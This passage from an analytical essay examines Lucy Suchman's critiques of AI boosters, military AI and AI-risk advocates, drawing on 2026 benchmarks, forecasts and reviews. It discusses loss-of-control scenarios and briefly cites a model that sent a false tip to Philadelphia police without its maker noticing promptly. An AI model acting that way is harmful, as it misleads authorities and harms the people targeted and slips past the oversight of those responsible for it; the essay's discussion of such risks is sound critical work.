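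Suchman could point out that a software company is an unusually closed setting, where everything the agent needs is already digital and researchers choose the tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development". Yet agents' success rates do not match the distinction between closed and open tasks very well. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. One might have expected the reverse, since a programmer can test whether code works, while someone who watches a training run has to notice trouble that nobody described beforehand. The two kinds of task may differ in many other ways, so these figures can't settle whether the distinction predicts success, but they do suggest that knowing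 whether a task is closed is a poor substitute for testing agents on it.

The trend extends beyond one company. METR, a group outside the laboratories that evaluates AI models, tested publicly available ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' abilities useful for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

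Tests of vision support Suchman's critique more strongly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Because the researchers chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, the results can't be used to estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. But they do show that a model can score well on one attempt and still be unreliable, which matters to anyone who might put such a system in a weapon.

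Two other benchmarks support this. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed on 61.8% of the counting questions in each of three runs, before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was added. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failed attempts at visual puzzles by cause and attributes only 5% to abstract reasoning. In 2018, UNIDIR told its readers that machines could "reliably perform better than humans" at image recognition. That was true for sets of labelled photographs, but eight years later much stronger models still miscount objects such as mugs. Suchman warned the delegates against this kind of inference from success on a limited test to a general ability.

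The results support her idea of a computational sensorium less clearly. The steam is in the picture file, so the models received the information, and the problem is how they used it. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* supports the idea better. It attributes 41% of failures to "latent inference", which roughly means that a model failed to work out something the picture implied but did not show, such as how many objects were hidden from view. People may do this easily because they have spent their lives picking things up and looking behind them. But these scores come from one autumn and don't show that the weakness will persist in future models.

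### Accomplishing a task and taking part in a conversation

These results affect two of Suchman's claims differently. The first is an empirical claim about what machines can do. She wrote in 2021 that there had been "notably little progress" towards systems capable of social interaction, but that is now out of date. At least in simple cases, current chatbots ask what a user meant and correct themselves when the user objects, which Weizenbaum found ELIZA could not do.

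The other claim is about what interaction is. It holds that people who talk to each other produce their understanding together and can hold each other to it, so a machine that only returns sentences is not taking part, even if the sentences are perfectly suitable. Similarly, a perfectly forged banknote can buy groceries, but its origin means it is not money. Benchmark scores are not evidence for or against a claim of this kind. Neither is the Turing test, which measures only whether a judge can tell a machine's answers from a person's. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes the positions on that test, including the view that language models have passed it and are still not intelligent.

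The usual reason for distrusting a pleasant exchange with a machine is that the user may be supplying the meaning. *Interactional foundations for critical AI literacies* follows Suchman in making this argument, and places language models in a long line of devices, including horoscopes, in which people find meaning that nobody put there. This explains much of what happened when Garfinkel's students made sense of a counsellor's random answers, but it can't explain a proof that a computer has checked.

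So evidence against the second claim would have to come from encounters in which the user's generosity can't explain the machine's success. Using Suchman's own method, researchers could put pairs of novices in front of an unfamiliar photocopier and give half of them help from an experienced person and half from a language model, both through the same text window. They could then transcribe everything, as she did, and record who noticed each misunderstanding, who repaired it, and whether the copies came out. *Humanity's First Exam* can't serve this purpose, because it uses single questions with no further exchange. If the experienced person did much better, Suchman would have strong evidence that people bring something to an encounter that the model lacks. If the model did as well across many jobs that nobody had prepared it for, it would be hard to maintain that it lacked the capacity to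 build and repair understanding.

Suchman might still say that the model was not really taking part, because it had no stake in the outcome and nobody could hold it to what it said. That is a defensible use of the word "interaction", but then no transcript could be evidence against her claim, and she could no longer draw predictions from it. A general considering buying a targeting system needs to know how often it will pick out the wrong person, which he can't learn from a definition of interaction.

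## Her disagreements with AI's promoters and with AI-risk advocates

Officials who buy military AI take much of their advice from *boosters*, people who promote AI as rapidly advancing, beneficial or strategically indispensable. In March 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the Pentagon, issued 750 pages of such advice. The commission, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended $40 billion of federal spending on AI. Suchman, who had followed its public meetings, replied with a short piece for the AI Now Institute on six premises that she thought the commissioners had left unexamined. Soon afterwards she discussed the premises with Hendrix.

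### Six unexamined premises

The commissioners assumed that Americans are secure when their country dominates militarily, and that military dominance now depends on leading in AI. Suchman, a US citizen, rejects both assumptions. She said her country's dominance of the world doesn't make her feel safer, and she suspects that militarism helps create the enmity it is meant to guard against. She also finds it odd to call the country vulnerable when, by her figures, it spends as much on defence as the next ten most militarised countries combined and has roughly 800 bases around the world. But a country can outspend all others and still be vulnerable to a new kind of weapon, which is what the commissioners feared.

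She also disputes the commission's independence. Its members came from companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, from the defence and intelligence agencies, and from universities with large Pentagon grants. Schmidt called them "a representative team of America". Suchman grants that they arguably had the expertise, but they also stood to gain from more spending on AI. That shared financial interest doesn't make their advice wrong, but it means none of them was likely to argue for spending less.

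Suchman also does not accept that AI is a coherent field that a country could dominate. She told Hendrix that it was "data analytics" under a marketing name, and that people had to prepare the data and judge the results. This description fits the AI of 2026 poorly, because a computer can now check a model's proofs. Her view of the buyers is more convincing. It seemed to her that many people in the Defense Department did not understand the technology.

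Whenever AI fell short, the commissioners took this as a reason to invest more. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) found the same habit in the Defense Department's calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023. In what they named the "one small problem" caveat, officials praise the progress of a military technology, then use a remaining problem to justify another round of grants. Widder and colleagues also show that calls labelled "basic research" draw academics into work on warfare. Officials borrow researchers' interests when they write the calls, and the calls then shape what researchers do. Two of the three authors had direct experience of this system. Gururaja was living on a Defense Department grant at the time, and Carnegie Mellon University, where he was studying and Widder had just finished his doctorate, gets 42% of its research funding from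 the department.

An unsolved problem is an ordinary reason to do research, and investment has overcome many of the limits AI had in 2021. The complaint is stronger against a funder who takes both success and failure as reasons to spend more on AI, because then no result could be a reason to spend less.

### The arms race and the self-fulfilling prophecy

The two remaining premises are that the United States is in an AI arms race with China and that autonomous weapons are inevitable. Suchman says that talk of arms races, and the investments it prompts, help to create them, though people speak as if they occurred naturally. Calling the situation a race makes a choice look like a necessity. It also keeps people from asking how the two countries might de-escalate, and she thinks it has always served weapons makers. The language remained in use after the commission ended. Bender (2026), in the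 encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, points to appeals to a race with China in a 2024 Senate roadmap and the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan.

The argument for autonomous weapons is similarly circular. The commissioners warned that AI would shorten decisions in war "from minutes to seconds", too fast for human thought, and concluded that armed forces would need more AI to keep up. But automation itself makes the fighting faster. Suppose two navies each let their software fire without waiting for an officer, because each expects the other to do so. Each now faces an enemy that reacts in seconds, and each can cite this as proof that it was right to automate. Suchman calls this "a kind of self fulfilling prophecy" and sees the prospect of faster war as a reason to negotiate agreements that slow it down. By her count, about thirty countries in 2021 wanted to ban weapons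 that find and strike targets automatically, and the United States opposed a ban.

The commissioners also promised machines that would perceive, decide and act faster and more accurately than people. Suchman replied that "we have no evidence for this". She is right to demand evidence about accuracy, but machines can plainly react faster than people. In 2015 she had made an exception for targets such as incoming missiles, whose signatures are specific enough for a machine to identify reliably.

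### *The Age of AI*

Later in 2021 Schmidt made his case to general readers in *The Age of AI*, written with Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Suchman and Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, reviewed it for The American Prospect (2021). They read the book as a companion to the commission's report and found the same strategies in both. Schmidt and his colleagues present the technology companies' computing power as critical national infrastructure, and they propose solutions that would enrich those companies and tie universities more closely to them. This makes the companies look too important to regulate or break up.

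Suchman and Whittaker single out the book's insistence that AI is inevitable and cannot be "uninvented". They think its authors had to keep repeating this because it isn't true and the public had begun to notice that it could refuse AI. Campaigners were winning battles against facial recognition and worker surveillance. The book treats such refusal as close to cowardice and calls whistleblowers "leakers and saboteurs".

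Their best evidence of self-interest, which any reader can check, is the book's choice of examples. Most come from Google or companies it owns, including AlphaZero, Google Translate and the protein-folding program AlphaFold. The Microsoft example is its racist chatbot Tay, and the Facebook example is its faulty content moderation.

Both sides are partly right about inevitability. People can't forget how to build a language model, but that doesn't mean any hospital or army must use one. The reviewers were too dismissive of the technology, however, when they wrote that the book described something with "no resemblance" to existing systems, including language models. Some of the book's grander phrases still sound silly, but in November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a language model had helped to find.

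The book is also less cheerful than their review suggests. The Nation's *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* disputes another critic's complaint that Kissinger's earlier scepticism had vanished from the book. It also quotes Schmidt imagining a computer that "correctly calculates" that winning a war means letting an aircraft carrier sink with 5,000 people aboard. Schmidt doubts that a human would make that decision, but he doesn't seem to doubt the calculation. In a real war, somebody would have to decide what the computer should count as winning, and much of the information it needed would be missing. Even when Schmidt worries about the machine, he assumes it has an ability that Suchman thinks boosters should have to demonstrate.

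### If the rivals are investing anyway

The promoters' best reply is that China is investing heavily in AI, whether or not anyone calls the situation an arms race. When Hendrix told Suchman that the Chinese were spending billions, she did not dispute the spending but answered with her general account of arms races. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in the debate about existential risk from AI, also describes the Chinese state as putting vast resources into AI research, partly for military purposes.

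One country can't escape a self-fulfilling prophecy just by recognizing it. In the example of the two navies, an admiral who accepts everything Suchman says must still decide how to respond to the other fleet, and she may lose her ships if she keeps her officers in charge and the other side doesn't. The argument therefore supports a treaty much better than it supports one country's restraint, and each side would need a way to check that the other was complying. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos from satellites, but satellites can't show whether a drone's software waits for permission to fire.

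Suchman could fairly answer that AI's promoters seldom use the reply to argue for a treaty. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, says the West has "empirically lost deterrence" against China and blames regulation and bureaucracy. The Brennan Center quotes him in an account of the Pentagon, whose annual budget has risen by more than 13% to $1 trillion. The Nation (2026) reports that, under the Pentagon's AI strategy, officials treat delays and procedural safeguards as liabilities. Suchman, in an essay for the Los Angeles Review of Books blog, urged Americans to challenge "proclamations of an inevitable AI arms race" and to spend the money on diplomacy, social justice and environmental protection instead. She is right that diplomacy belongs among the options, but military commanders would still want a plan in case talks failed.

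### The case against AI-risk advocates

AI-risk advocates argue that advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe, and that preventing this should be a priority. Hendrix suggested to Suchman that the commission owed some of its thinking to one of the best-known advocates, the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom explores what would follow if machines far surpassed human intelligence, including the possibility that whoever built them first would have an unbeatable advantage. Without discussing Bostrom's reasoning, Suchman answered that the term "AI" makes data analysis look "quite magical", and that many people in the field doubted that AI would exceed human capacities.

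Her wider case has three steps, and she states only part of it outright:

1. AI-risk advocates, like boosters, treat AI as a thing with its own agency. This is an inference from her answer about Bostrom and her general objection to such talk.
2. Treating AI this way raises its standing and draws attention away from the people who build and fund it. In 2023 she wrote that a stable picture of AI enables further investment, and in her latest article Suchman wants to "foreground the human agencies and political economies" responsible for what computers do. That warnings about superintelligence push these into the background is again an inference.
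3. Controversy can therefore strengthen what it criticises. This is her own claim. Suchman argues in the 2023 article that AI's controversial status reaffirms both that "it" exists and that it acts, so critics who leave this picture alone "risk contributing to its uncontroversial reproduction". She means controversies about AI in general, so the warning applies to people who complain that "AI is racist" as well as to those who fear extinction.

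Many AI-risk advocates do talk as the first step describes, but their argument doesn't depend on it. They need to show only that people train a system to pursue goals, that it pursues them in harmful ways, and that its makers notice too late or can't stop it. None of this requires a machine free of human relations. People build dams, inspect them and profit from them, and a dam can still flood the valley below. The model that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police depended on Anthropic for everything, yet the company was slow to learn of the tip.

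Suchman might reply that people can switch off any machine that depends on them, but her own work suggests a reason to doubt this. In her 2015 article on autonomous weapons, she cites the sociologist Michel Callon for the idea of *irreversibility*, which means that a technology becomes harder to undo as money, political commitments and infrastructure build up around it. People can lose control of a machine even though its off switch still works, because too many of them rely on it. AI-risk advocates could adopt this argument without claiming that machines want anything.

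The claim about attention is also too broad. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a prominent AI-risk advocate, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He would have little reason to give employees the advice in that title if he thought the companies didn't matter. *Why do we need social singularity?* traces today's AI to the military–industrial complex and names the corporations that control leading research.

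There is better evidence that warnings can strengthen AI's promoters. A cautious reader who is told that the first country to build superintelligence would be unbeatable may conclude that nobody should build it, but a government may conclude that it must build it first. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi write that many founders and funders of generative AI believed in the "Singularity", the moment when machines outgrow human intelligence, and built their business strategies around it. In that story the machines may destroy humanity or make people "as gods", so anyone who repeats the warning also promotes the belief that the machines could be that powerful.

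But controversy can also destroy an industry. Opponents of nuclear power talked about it as a single fearsome thing too, and Germany shut down its last reactors in 2023. Suchman's claim is fair, since she says only that critics of AI "risk" strengthening it. It would take evidence to establish whether their warnings have attracted more investment than they have deterred.

### What the forecasters expect

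In 2021, it was reasonable for Suchman to remark that many in the field doubted superhuman AI. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

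Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of prediction) said 2047. These dates are about twenty years later than the first group's, though the two groups were forecasting different milestones and the panel answered in April and May, before the mathematical results of the autumn.

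The number of people who doubt or believe Bostrom's argument is weak evidence about whether he is right, as it was in 2021. But many well-informed people now expect superhuman AI within their careers, so pointing to doubters is no longer enough to dismiss his argument.

### The letter against killer robots

Suchman has nevertheless campaigned alongside people who hold such fears. On 28 July 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers released an open letter calling for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and Suchman signed it too. Journalists illustrated the story with pictures from *Terminator 3* and named Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak as signatories. In *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon* (2015), Suchman wrote that these celebrities mattered less to her than the many computer scientists who signed, "not a group prone to political calls to action".

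Suchman wrote that the signatories were worried about armed forces gradually automating their weapons, a more mundane concern than a sentient robot. Armed forces might soon let software identify people as targets, such as anyone in a certain area or anyone who fitted a machine-readable profile. Such a weapon would probably look like a tank or a jet fighter. Suchman objected that handing a machine the "decision to kill" removes the deliberation that the word "decision" implies. It also makes it hard to say who is responsible for a death, and the laws of war depend on somebody being responsible.

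The letter also warned that an arms race was almost inevitable if any major military power pushed ahead with such weapons. Suchman later objected to talk of a race when the commission used it to justify spending. The letter used the prospect of a race to argue for a treaty, so such talk doesn't always serve the arms industry.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, published the letter. It was also funding a project on human control of weapons that Suchman describes in her article. Signatories had to agree about one use of machines, but could still disagree about whether machines would ever outthink people.

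### Two neighbouring critics

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, criticizes many of the same targets as Suchman. Suchman discussed Kissinger and military hype on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the podcast Bender hosts with Alex Hanna. Like Suchman, Bender denies that "AI" refers to a coherent set of technologies, but she is more hostile to the systems themselves. She calls AI an ideology and a "parlor trick". She argues that readers make sense of any text by imagining a mind behind it, even when a language model produced the text by manipulating linguistic form. Suchman's focus on what people do together makes it easier for her to accept the results of 2026. Bender maintains that the systems sold as AI are "all purpose-built", which is hard to reconcile with a single model that writes software and proves theorems.

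Bender, following Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, also places the goal of human-level AI in a group of ideologies rooted in twentieth-century eugenics. Even if that history is right, it doesn't show whether a very capable system would be hard to control. Suchman's complaint that talk of autonomous AI hides who is responsible doesn't depend on where the goal came from.

Farrell and Shalizi share her impatience with stories about the Singularity and call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They compare these models to libraries, markets and bureaucracies, all of which reorganise relations among people. Someone who uses a language model is indirectly dealing with everyone whose writing went into it, under the illusion of dealing only with a machine. Suchman could accept most of this. But she usually starts by questioning whether AI is a thing at all,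 while they focus on language models, call them "a new force in the world" and ask what they are doing to society. Their approach is easier to reconcile with the evidence of 2026, and it meets her demand that critics be specific about the technique.

Their comparison of language models to markets is less comforting than it may sound. Markets have no minds, yet they have ruined people in ways that no trader intended and that governments struggled to stop. A language model could be a social technology in their sense and still become hard to control.
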